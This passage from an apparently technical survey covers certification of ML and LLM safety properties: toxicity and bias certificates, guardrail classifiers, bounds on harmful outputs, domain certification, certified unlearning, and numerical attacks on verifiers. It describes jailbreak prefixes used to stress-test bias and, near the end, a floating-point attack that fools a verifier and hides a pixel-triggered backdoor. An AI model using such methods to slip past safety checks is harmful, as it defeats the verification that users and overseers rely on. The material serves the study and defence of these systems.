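With so few sentences, the 95% confidence interval for the toxicity detector is about 36% to 64%. The ten-block network may treat the genders less equally than the eight-block one, or it may only be harder to verify. In a separate test, adding sentences with substituted synonyms to the training data raised another toxicity detector's certified share from 0% to 44%, while its accuracy stayed at 91%.

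The results for gender depend heavily on how Chen and colleagues trained the embeddings. Without the special training, "male" and "female" were 0.76 apart and no sentence had a certificate. With it, the related terms were at most 0.0003 apart, in a space whose coordinates span about 3.4. The network then received nearly identical inputs for these terms, which makes the proof much easier. Other words, such as occupations, could still act as proxies for gender.

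For toxicity, Chen and colleagues treat the 50 nearest neighbours of each toxic term as equivalent to it. Many of these neighbours are word fragments or unrelated obscenities, and the published examples of toxic terms include "gay". The certificate is valid for these replacements, but most people would not call them synonyms. It covers a deliberate misspelling only if the misspelling's embedding lies within the certified radius.

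### Regions in a guardrail's representation space

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, define harm by example. They ran 10,000 harmful prompts through a guardrail classifier and recorded the vector x that reaches its last layer for each one. The last layer computes a score between 0 and 1,

σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and the classifier flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Kezins and colleagues drew a box around the recorded vectors, after rotating the axes to make it fit tightly. Interval arithmetic is exact for a single affine layer like this one, so it gives the lowest value z_min that w · x + b takes in the box. Since σ always increases, the classifier flags the whole box exactly when σ(z_min) > τ. For example, let w = (2, −1), b = 0 and τ = 0.5. If x₁ lies in [1, 3] and x₂ in [0, 1], z_min is 1 and the lowest score is 0.73, so the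 box has a certificate. If x₁ can fall to 0.2, the lowest score is 0.35 and the proof fails.

The method did not certify any single box or collection of smaller boxes for any of the three classifiers, which were built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three have safety holes. But some of the harmful prompts used to build the boxes received scores as low as 0.002 to 0.070. One missed prompt inside a box rules out a certificate, and ordinary testing also finds such prompts.

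Kezins and colleagues also fitted Gaussian distributions to the vectors and calculated how much of the distributions' probability lies above the threshold. The table compares this coverage with the share of 100 harmful test prompts that each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Threshold | Test prompts flagged | Gaussian coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 90% |
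| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100% | 80% |

The best classifier on real prompts has only the second-highest coverage. The 10,000 prompts may include harder ones than the test set, or the Gaussians may fit the vectors poorly. If the fit is poor, coverage depends on it as much as on the classifier. Lowering BERT's threshold to 0.13 raises its coverage to 100%, but BERT then flags 59 of 100 harmless prompts.

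Even a certified box might contain few new harmful prompts. Along any one direction, a new prompt's vector falls outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones with probability 2/9,901. If the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B's vectors varied independently, about 44% of new harmful prompts would land inside the box. In a test with boxes built from 9,900 prompts, 23% did, and using several smaller boxes raised this only to 28%.

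### The probability of a toxic answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and samples one, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Toxic answers rarely have zero probability, so a useful certificate bounds their total probability p.

The simplest method is to sample. If n independent answers include no toxic one, then with 95% confidence

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

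For 3,000 answers, the bound is about 0.1%. It requires no access to the model's internals and works for models of any size, so it is a natural baseline for more elaborate certificates.

If every answer comes from the same prompt, the bound holds for that prompt. If each comes from a new random prompt, the bound holds only for the average over the distribution those prompts were drawn from. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 always produces toxic text. A test with 3,000 random prompts has a 97% chance of missing all such prompts, but an attacker who knows one can use it every time. Errors in the rule that identifies toxic text also affect the bound. If a classifier catches only 90% of toxic answers, a bound of 0.1% on flagged answers allows 0.11% to be toxic. Very small probabilities require very large samples, with a bound of one in a billion taking about three billion answers.

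Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability p of a harmful answer from above by sampling. If none of n sampled answers is harmful, their two-sided interval gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 0.12% for 3,000 answers. Their new result is a lower bound. All possible answers form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of a branch is the product of the token probabilities along it. The probabilities of separate harmful branches add up to at most p, however the search found them, so this bound has no chance of error, unlike the sampling bound.

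They tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, generating only 1,000 tokens per method. For one prompt to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the lower bound was 6 × 10⁻⁷ and the upper bound from sampling was 4.9%, about 80,000 times larger. On the same prompt, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.6, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, raised the lower bound from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 8 × 10⁻⁸.

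The method assumes that an answer with a harmful beginning is harmful whatever follows. This holds for the word lists used in most of these experiments, but a classifier may no longer label an answer harmful when a later sentence condemns an earlier one. Wadhwa and colleagues note that a lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but cannot show that it is safe.

BEAVER, the verifier of Wadhwa and colleagues, gives upper and lower bounds on p without statistical error. It explores the same tree, always extending the most probable unfinished answer, and applies the chosen rule to each completed answer. Suppose the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 0.90 and the toxic ones 0.02. The remaining 0.08 is undecided, so p lies between 0.02 and 0.10. Further search can only narrow this range. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order resolves every answer above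 a given probability with fewer model runs.

The BEAVER experiments covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three tasks: toxicity, leaks of private information and insecure code. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of a bad answer exceeds a chosen threshold. BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method with the same budget. Verifying randomly chosen prompts also gave a guarantee for a whole distribution of adversarial contexts: for every model and task, at least 42% of them were risky, with 95% confidence.

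Proving a prompt safe takes much more work, because the search must account for nearly all the probability. If an answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. Even if every answer were that likely, showing that at most 0.1% of the probability is toxic would take more than 37,000 answers. Sampling can reach the same bound with 3,000 answers, but with a 5% chance of error.

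### Staying within a domain for every prompt

None of these probability bounds holds for a prompt that an attacker chooses freely. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) gives a bound that holds for such prompts, for models with a narrow purpose such as answering medical questions. The method adds a small "guide" model G, trained only on text from the intended domain. G does not take the user's prompt as input, so the prompt cannot manipulate it.

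Let L(y | x) be the probability that the main model answers prompt x with y, let G(y) be the probability of y under the guide, and let N be the number of tokens in y. The system draws an answer from L and releases it only if

log₂(L(y | x)/G(y)) ≤ kN,

where k is a chosen limit. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in total, and then declines to answer. An answer can pass only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y), so each attempt returns y with at most that probability. Over T attempts, the probability that the system M returns y satisfies

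M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y) for every prompt x.

With k = 5 and T = 1, if the guide gives each token of a 20-token off-topic answer a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, then G(y) is 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. For a medical answer of the same length whose tokens each have a probability of 1/8 under the guide, the bound is 2⁴⁰, which is above 1 and so doesn't restrict the answer. The bound is weaker for short off-topic answers. At the same probability per token, it is about 0.001 for an off-topic answer of two tokens.

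In the medical experiment, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million parameters. They used questions and answers on other subjects as examples of forbidden text. To measure how much the filter reduced accuracy, they used PubMedQA, a medical test, and counted a question as correct only if the main model chose the right option and the filter accepted the full correct answer.

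| Bound on each forbidden answer | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| none | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

These bounds apply to one answer at a time, and only to answers in a finite test collection. Emde and colleagues suggest that a service with ten requests per second could limit forbidden answers from a given collection to about one a year by choosing a bound of about 10⁻⁹. But if the collection has 1,000 answers, their combined probability could be as high as 10⁻⁶, which allows about 300 a year. There are vastly more possible off-topic answers. In the 20-token example, bounding all of them together would require the guide to give them a total probability below about 10⁻³⁰.

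An on-topic answer can also be harmful. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a small guide may not distinguish an answer from its opposite, so dangerous medical advice could pass. The guide also scores an answer without using the question as input. "Once a year" is a sensible answer about tax returns, and a tax assistant might give it to someone who asks how often to shower. The method does not suit general-purpose assistants, which have no narrow domain to enforce.

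### Bias over distributions of prompts

Sampling can also bound how often a model treats demographic groups differently. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) use sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. They add the same random prefix to every prompt in a set, collect the answers, and use an automatic detector to check them for bias. Fifty random prefixes give a 95% confidence interval for the probability that a set of answers is unbiased.

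The table shows average intervals over 250 sets about men and women in various professions. Random prefixes are meaningless strings of tokens. Adversarial prefixes combine and alter published jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to bypass safety training.

| Model | Unbiased without prefix | Random prefixes | Adversarial prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
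| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

A perfect result on 50 samples gives an interval of 93–100%, the highest possible in this test. The differences in the last column are far larger than the sampling error, and a test without prefixes would not have shown them. But some models appear unbiased because they refuse to answer.

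These certificates describe average behaviour over the chosen prefixes, whereas Chen and colleagues cover the worst replacement within a radius. An attacker could find a prefix that works more often than the average one. The detector also agreed with human judgement in only 76% of cases. *Compared to What?* (2026) objects that tests of this kind attribute every difference between answers to the demographic group, although models also react to harmless changes of wording. Measuring how much the answers change after a neutral rewording would help separate the two effects.

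### Do regions of vectors correspond to sentences?

A region of vectors may not exactly match the set of texts it represents. It may contain points that no text produces. As in any relaxation, these extra points can only make a proof fail needlessly. The region may also leave out texts that matter, and a successful proof does not apply to those texts.

In the networks of Chen and colleagues, each embedding can take a continuous range of values, but only 30,522 of them belong to tokens, so the proof covers far more than real token replacements. The more serious problem is that it doesn't cover paraphrases that add a word or change the word order.

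Kezins and colleagues place their regions after nearly all of the network's processing, where a paraphrase may well be close to the original. But they cannot turn a point back into text, so when a proof fails at a new point, they cannot tell whether any prompt could produce it. A harmful prompt of an unfamiliar type may also fall outside every region, where the certificate gives no protection. Chaudhary and colleagues face a similar problem in one experiment that adds noise to the embeddings of a jailbreak, because users of an ordinary chat service can enter only text.

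### Model sizes

Only Chen and colleagues give a proof that covers every layer of a transformer, and their models are tiny. Each embedding has eight numbers, and the embedding table has about 244,000. They left out BERT, a language model from 2018, because verifying it was intractable. The other studies cover much larger models by analysing less of the computation.

| Study | Largest model | What the method examines | What the guarantee covers |
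|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 10 blocks, 8 numbers per embedding | every layer | word replacements in one sentence |
| Kezins and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | the last layer | a region of internal vectors |
| Nazeri and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | part of the tree of answers | one prompt |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 70 billion parameters | part of the tree of answers | one prompt, or a distribution by sampling |
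| Emde and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | probabilities of complete answers | particular answers to any prompt |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | GPT-4 and other commercial models | sampled answers | a distribution of prompts |

Methods that examine only a model's answers can be used at commercial scale because their bounds do not become looser as the model gains layers. BEAVER and domain certification also need the model's token probabilities, so the developer of a closed model could apply them more easily than an outsider. The method of Chaudhary and colleagues needed only the answers and generated a certificate in one to two minutes for models that respond reasonably fast.

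## Certificates of unlearning

An unlearning certificate compares a model with one trained without certain data, whereas certificates of robustness, fairness or non-toxic output describe how a finished model behaves. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased, but a trained model can retain information about the data after the files are deleted. Developers may also want to remove outdated or corrupted examples.

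### Exact unlearning

Exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining from scratch without the deleted data. Since training is usually random, "the same result" means the same probability distribution over models. The simplest method is to retrain, but this takes a lot of computation if deletion requests arrive often.

SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated" training), which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2019, reduces the computation needed for retraining. It divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions. Deleting an example then requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it. SISA also trains each model on its data in slices and saves a checkpoint before adding each new slice, so retraining can start from the last checkpoint that the example did not influence.

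With 50,000 examples in ten shards, one deletion requires retraining one model on at most 4,999 examples. But each model learns from only a tenth of the data, which can lower accuracy. Ten random deletions would also affect about 6.5 shards on average. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning* (Dine and Furon, 2026) describes the trade-off between memory and accuracy as the main limitation of SISA at scale.

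### The definition of certified unlearning

Certified unlearning accepts a small difference from retraining in exchange for speed. Let A(D) be the model that training produces from the data D, F the set of examples to forget, and U the model after unlearning. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, required that for every set T of possible models

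Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^(ε_u) · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T] + δ and

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T] ≤ e^(ε_u) · Pr[U ∈ T] + δ.

The two inequalities rule out models that either unlearning or retraining produces often but the other almost never does. Such models would reveal whether the deleted data had been used in training. If ε_u = 0.5 and δ is negligible, an observer who initially considers unlearning and retraining equally likely can become at most 62% sure of either after seeing the model.

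Unlearned weights can reveal deleted data even when they are close to the retrained weights. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one weight is non-zero if the training data included a particular example and zero otherwise. An unlearning method that shrinks this weight to 0.001 produces nearly the same model as retraining, but the non-zero weight still reveals that the example was used. Random noise can hide such traces.

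Suppose the "model" is the mean of 1,000 values between 0 and 1. Deleting one value moves the mean by at most Δ = 0.001. If unlearning keeps the old mean and adds Gaussian noise, the result must be hard to distinguish from the new mean with the same amount of noise. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, use a standard formula for the noise that is enough when ε_u is below 1:

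σ = (Δ/ε_u) √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

For ε_u = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard deviation σ is about 0.0097, or roughly ten times the largest possible shift. Deleting ten values at once could move the mean by 0.01 and would require ten times as much noise. (For a mean, exact unlearning is easy, because one can store the sum and subtract the deleted value. Neural networks have no such shortcut.)

The definition comes from differential privacy, which applies the same two inequalities to training. A training algorithm is differentially private if its output distribution barely changes when any one example in any dataset changes. A model trained this way needs no unlearning step, since it never depended much on any single example. A model can also allow exact unlearning without being differentially private. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and can forget one exactly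 by deleting it.

Differential privacy usually lowers accuracy much more than certified unlearning does, because it must protect every example in advance. Guo and colleagues compared two ways to allow ten deletions from a classifier of house numbers. With a privacy parameter of about 0.1, a fully private network was 22.7% accurate. A private network followed by a linear layer with its own unlearning method was 71.2% accurate.

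### Removing an example from a linear model

The method of Guo and colleagues applies to linear models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. Training minimises

L(w) = Σ ℓ(w · xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖²,

where n is the number of examples and λ > 0 sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. This function has a single minimum w*. Unlearning an example takes one Newton step towards the minimum for the remaining data:

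w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹g.

Here g is the deleted example's contribution to the gradient at w*, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. The gradients of all examples add up to zero at w*, so removing one leaves a gradient of −g. The Newton step estimates how far the minimum has moved.

For squared losses the step is exact. The mean of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 is 0.5, which minimises half the sum of squared distances to the three values. To delete 0.9, we set g = 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 and H = 2. The step gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, the mean of the other two values.

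In logistic regression the curvature changes along the way, so a small gradient remains at w⁻. If every input has length at most 1, Guo and colleagues' theorem bounds the length of this remaining gradient by

1/(λ²(n − 1)).

With 10,001 examples, the bound is 1 for λ = 0.01 and 0.01 for λ = 0.1. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a bound computed from the actual data was several orders of magnitude smaller, but still far above the true value.

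Even a small remaining gradient can leak information, because its direction depends on the deleted example. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term b · w to the loss before training, where b is a vector of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If a gradient u remains after unlearning, the resulting weights are exactly those that retraining would produce with noise b − u instead of b. Since u is small compared with the noise, b − u is almost as likely as b, and an observer cannot reliably tell unlearning from retraining.

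This noise sets a budget. The remaining gradients may have a total length of at most

σε_u/c, where δ = 1.5·exp(−c²/2).

For ε_u = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, c is about 4.4. Each deletion uses part of the budget, and the model must be retrained once the budget runs out. More noise or a larger λ allows more deletions but lowers accuracy. Deleting unusually shaped digits uses the most budget because they influence the model most.

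Guo and colleagues also applied the method to the last layer of neural networks. If the earlier layers are trained on public data, only the last layer needs unlearning.

| Task | Layers before the linear model | Time to unlearn | Time to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | none | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| Scene photographs | trained on public data | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| Film reviews | trained on public data | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
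| House numbers | differentially private | 0.27 s | 1.5 h |

On the scene photographs, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3% in return for more than 10,000 deletions before retraining, with ε_u = 1.

### Why non-convex networks break the method

The loss of a neural network has many minima, and retraining may reach a different one. Its curvature can also be negative, in which case a Newton step may increase the loss. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1 and a peak at 0. At w = 0.4, the slope is −1.34 and the second derivative is −2.08. Moving right would lower the loss, but the Newton step goes left to about −0.25, where the loss is higher. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) adds that the method may not converge when the original model is far from the retrained one.

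Zhang and colleagues make two changes. They add a damping constant λ to the curvature, and they limit the length of the weight vector to C during training. With λ = 5, the step in the example ends at 0.86, close to the minimum at 1. For networks, they prove that the distance between the damped step's result and the retrained model is at most

2C(MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, and M limits how fast that matrix changes. The noise formula above then turns this distance into a certificate.

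However, the bound is very loose. Any two weight vectors of length at most C are within 2C of each other, so the original model is within 2C of the retrained one before any update. When the curvature is negative in some direction, λ_min is below zero and the new bound is always larger than 2C. The Newton step may bring the model closer to the retrained one, but the bound does not reflect this improvement.

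In an experiment on CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0 to 10,000 lowered the computed bound from 35,078 to 43.8, while the actual distance stayed near 26. For ε_u = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a bound of 43.8 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 424 on every weight, which would make the network useless. The reported accuracies are almost unchanged, so the noise must have been far smaller.

| CIFAR-10 model | Forgotten images | Retained images | Test images |
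|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.97% | 90.71% | 83.04% |
| Retrained | 82.67% | 90.10% | 82.39% |
| Certified unlearning | 87.83% | 90.68% | 83.04% |

On the forgotten images, the unlearned model behaves like the original model rather than the retrained one, although these figures vary by more than three points between runs. Zhang and colleagues could not compute M, so they chose it by hand, which they acknowledge makes the stated certification level imprecise. For ReLU networks, no finite M exists because the gradient jumps where a neuron switches between active and inactive. The method was over ten times faster than retraining, but these results do not establish a useful certificate for a deep network.

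Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, point out that real deletion requests often come from one group of users or concern one topic, so deletion changes the data distribution. A single Newton step then approximates retraining poorly and requires more noise. They replace it with several shorter steps, each restricted to a region where the approximation is reliable.

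### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid the need to estimate the retrained model. They first shrink the weights to length at most C₀ if necessary, then fine-tune on the retained data only. Each step is

w ← w − γ(clip(g) + λw) + noise,

where γ is the step size, clip(g) shortens the gradient to length at most C₁ if it is longer, and λ now sets the strength of weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero.

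The proof compares two runs of this procedure, one starting from the original model and one from a model trained without the deleted data. Weight decay multiplies the distance between them by 1 − γλ at each step, clipping limits how far the gradients can push them apart, and the noise hides the remaining difference. The proof doesn't require a convex loss or an estimate of M.

The certificate compares the unlearned model with the result of applying the same noisy procedure to a retrained model, and both can be equally inaccurate. For example, replacing the weights with random numbers would satisfy the definition perfectly, so a certificate is of little use unless the model also stays accurate.

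Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied the method to a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They also proved that Koloskova and colleagues' analysis requires a minimum amount of noise per weight, however many steps the procedure takes. In a network with d weights, the noise vector has a typical length of σ√d. With a million weights and σ = 0.01, this length is 10, which can easily be much larger than a clipped gradient.

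Dolgova and Stich therefore split the weight space into orthogonal blocks and fine-tune one block at a time, adding noise only to that block. With 100 equal blocks, the noise vector at each step is a tenth as long. After the last block, they fine-tune the whole network without noise. They proved that this still gives an (ε_u, δ) guarantee, in which the privacy losses of the blocks add up. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their method lost much less accuracy than the original method.

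They also argue that the original guarantee is too strong to allow fast unlearning, because it holds for any two starting points, including a network with random weights. Suppose T steps of fine-tuning from the trained model give a good network with a failure rate of 5%. For ε_u = 0.5, T steps from random weights must then also give a good network, with a failure rate of at most about 8.2%. Starting from random weights is training from scratch, so if T were much smaller than the number of steps that retraining needs, the procedure would itself be a faster way to retrain.

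Certified unlearning does not require such a strong guarantee, because the only starting points that matter are the original model and the retrained one. Dolgova and Stich replace the limit C₀ with an estimate of the distance between these two, which allows less noise. The certificate then holds only if the estimate is correct, and checking it directly would require the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

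### Many deletions in a row

Deletion requests usually arrive one after another, so errors can build up. In Guo and colleagues' method, the worst-case remaining gradient grows in proportion to the number of deletions, because each update uses only the gradient of the newly deleted example and does not correct earlier errors.

*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses updates that recompute the gradient on all the retained data. With this gradient, a Newton step also corrects most of the error left by earlier deletions. The analysis covers convex models whose number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples, and it allows a fixed share of the data to be deleted.

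The number of Newton steps per deletion depends on whether the certificate covers each published model separately or the whole sequence of published models, which an observer could compare. It also depends on whether the operator can keep an unpublished copy without noise for the next update or must continue from the noisy published model.

| Starting point for the next deletion | Steps, each model certified separately | Steps, whole sequence certified |
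|---|---|---|
| Unpublished model without noise | 1 | 2 |
| Published model with noise | 2 | 3 |

Shang and colleagues proved that these numbers of steps are enough with high probability and that fewer are not enough in the worst case. Certifying a whole sequence of T deletions also requires √T times as much noise at the same precision, or about 17 times as much for 300 deletions. The extra Newton step improves the precision enough to keep the loss of accuracy small.

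Results for a single deletion also depend on the definitions used. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) found that good accuracy requires at least two steps, whereas *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) obtained guarantees for one step under a certificate designed for Gaussian noise.

Shang and colleagues tested logistic regression with 1,200 examples and 300 weights, deleting 300 examples one at a time. When the certificate covered the whole sequence, their method needed about 125 to 132 times fewer arithmetic operations than gradient descent. In 14 of 3,000 deletions, three Newton steps were not enough, and a slower fallback method completed the deletion. The theorems do not cover neural networks, or requests that depend on models published earlier, such as when someone asks for deletion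 because a published model revealed something about them.

### Bounding every possible training run

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) applies bound propagation to training. The method keeps an interval for each weight that contains every value training could reach under a stated change to the data. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker's generalisation bounds use reachable weights in the same way.

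At each training step, interval arithmetic first bounds the network's outputs and then each example's gradient over all weights in the current intervals. To cover the removal of up to k examples from a batch of b, the method finds the largest possible average gradient by adding the b − k largest upper bounds and dividing by b − k. The smallest average comes from the b − k smallest lower bounds. The new interval for a weight is then

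[w_low − α·g_high, w_high − α·g_low],

where α is the step size and g_low and g_high are the bounds on the average gradient.

Consider a model with a single weight w = 0.5, trained to match the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. With half the squared distance as the loss, each gradient is w minus the value, which gives 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.5. If any one example may be missing, the average gradient is largest without the last value and smallest without the first:

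g_high = (0.4 + 0.2 − 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.167 and g_low = (0.2 − 0.1 − 0.5)/3 ≈ −0.133.

With α = 0.3, the weight after one step lies in [0.45, 0.54]. Both ends are exact, because removing 1.0 gives 0.45 and removing 0.1 gives 0.54.

At the next step, the method returns [0.388, 0.595], but the true range is [0.415, 0.568]. A larger weight has a larger gradient, so each step of training reduces it more and shrinks the differences between possible weights by 30%. Interval arithmetic combines the largest weight with the gradient of the smallest, so it increases these differences by 30% instead. After ten steps, the interval is about 3.8 wide, while the true range is 0.29 wide. In networks with many weights, the bounds can be looser still because they allow a different example to be missing for each weight and in each batch.

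Sosnin and colleagues measured the looseness on a classifier with ten weights and 128 training examples, one of which might have the wrong label. The final intervals took 2.2 seconds to compute, and their widths added up to 339.7. An exact method that encodes the whole training run as one optimisation problem gave a total of 15.3, but took 54 minutes. Larger batches and fewer passes through the data keep the intervals narrower. For larger networks, the interval method typically takes less than three times as long as ordinary training.

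Once training ends, the intervals for the weights lead to bounds on the scores for any input. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed change to the data can alter the prediction. The same computation therefore gives different certificates, depending on which changes it allows:

- **Poisoning:** an attacker may alter or replace up to k examples. The certificate shows that the attack cannot change the prediction. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training must clip each gradient to limit their influence.
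- **Unlearning:** up to k examples may be missing. The certificate shows that retraining without them would give the same prediction.
- **Privacy:** up to k examples may be different. If the prediction cannot change, an operator can add less noise to keep it differentially private. For a binary classifier with a privacy parameter of 2 and k = 15, the scale of the noise falls from 0.5 to about 0.02, though the two cases use different noise distributions.

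Removing data gave the tightest bounds, since it adds no unknown examples. For poisoning, Sosnin and colleagues tested a network that detects abnormal retinal scans, fine-tuning only its last layer. With about 600 wrong labels in a batch of 6,000, certified accuracy fell below the network's accuracy before fine-tuning. On MNIST with wrong labels, a method that trains 3,000 separate models gave stronger guarantees than intervals at every attack size, but it took about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for intervals.

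This kind of unlearning certificate differs from an (ε_u, δ) guarantee, and Sosnin and colleagues say it fits neither exact nor approximate unlearning. It leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who can inspect them may still find traces of the deleted data. But if a service reveals only predicted labels and every label has a certificate, its answers match those of a retrained model. This assumes that retraining uses the same starting weights, order of examples and settings. The service could stay online until it receives more than k deletion requests.

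### Can anyone check that unlearning happened?

Thudi and colleagues objected in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that the final weights cannot show whether unlearning took place. Different datasets can lead to the same model, so a model may already match one trained without the deleted data. For example, the mean of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 is 0.5 with or without the middle value. An operator could then claim to have unlearned that value without doing anything.

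A record of the training run does not prove unlearning either, because each step depends only on the average gradient of a batch. An operator could replace a batch containing the deleted example with another that has nearly the same average gradient, producing a record that leads to the same weights without the example. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the algorithm, and that an auditor can check only that the operator ran a particular procedure.

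The (ε_u, δ) definition partly addresses this objection because it compares the output distributions of two procedures instead of two sets of weights. But it does not help an outsider who sees only one model and does not trust the operator. Someone would still have to verify that the operator ran the procedure on the right data and drew the noise at random.

Researchers often test unlearning with membership inference attacks, which use a model's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training data. A failed attack does not prove deletion, just as a failed search for adversarial examples does not prove robustness. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes audits of execution records, and cryptographic proofs that a prescribed computation ran, although these proofs do not account for its rounding errors.

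### Deleting data and removing a capability

An unlearning certificate shows only that a model resembles one trained without the deleted data. It does not show that the model has lost a capability, because a model trained without that data may have learned the same thing from other examples. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the network retrained without the forgotten images still classified 82.67% of them correctly, close to its 82.39% accuracy on test images. Likewise, deleting one chemistry textbook from a language model's training data would leave most of its knowledge of chemistry intact if hundreds of other chemistry textbooks remained.

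To remove a capability by deleting training data, a developer would have to find all the data that support it. This is easy for a class of labelled images, since a classifier trained without any pictures of cats does not learn to predict "cat". It is much harder for a skill that a language model can learn by combining information from many sources.

Conversely, suppressing a capability does not delete data. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that trains the network to do worse on the forgotten images. The network's accuracy fell to 79.60% on those images, three points below that of the retrained network, and to 78.66% on test images. Unusually low accuracy on particular images can itself reveal that someone asked for their deletion.

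Unlearning also doesn't prevent a network from relearning what it forgot. When Zhang and colleagues trained the unlearned networks on the forgotten images, those produced by most methods returned to the original model's loss within one pass through the data. A certificate that a capability is gone would have to bound the model's performance on the task itself, and cover later fine-tuning if others can change the weights.

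## What a certificate guarantees about a deployed system

A certificate is a theorem about a mathematical function, but a deployed model is a program running on a particular machine. The guarantee may fail for the program because computers round numbers or because the software that issued the certificate contains errors. Even a correct certificate may not cover the attacks that matter to the model's users.

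### Rounding and the order of operations

Most verification theorems assume exact real numbers. Computers instead use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after every operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of the operations. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 1 rounds back to 1,000, so

(1,000 + 1) − 1,000 = 0, but (1,000 − 1,000) + 1 = 1.

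Floating-point formats keep about 7 significant digits (32-bit) or 16 (64-bit), but networks add up very many products, and different processors and software libraries add them in different orders. *TAO* (2025) notes that the order can also vary with scheduling, and that removing this variation slows computation and takes engineering effort.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) turned this effect into an attack in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. They built a network around a neuron whose largest value is ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The complete verifier MIPVerify, which passes the problem to an optimisation solver, lost the 1 to rounding and so reported that all inputs get the same label, although some get the other one. This happened for all 8,500 parameter settings tested, with each of three solvers.

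A weight of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious, so Zombori and colleagues also tried replacing it with smaller weights spread over several layers. With 20 layers, the average weight is about 6.5, and the attack still worked in most cases. They then attached such a network to a digit classifier as a backdoor. The combined network passes verification like the original, but an attacker can trigger arbitrary behaviour by brightening the top-left pixel, which is always black in MNIST. Very small changes to the weights disable this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible.

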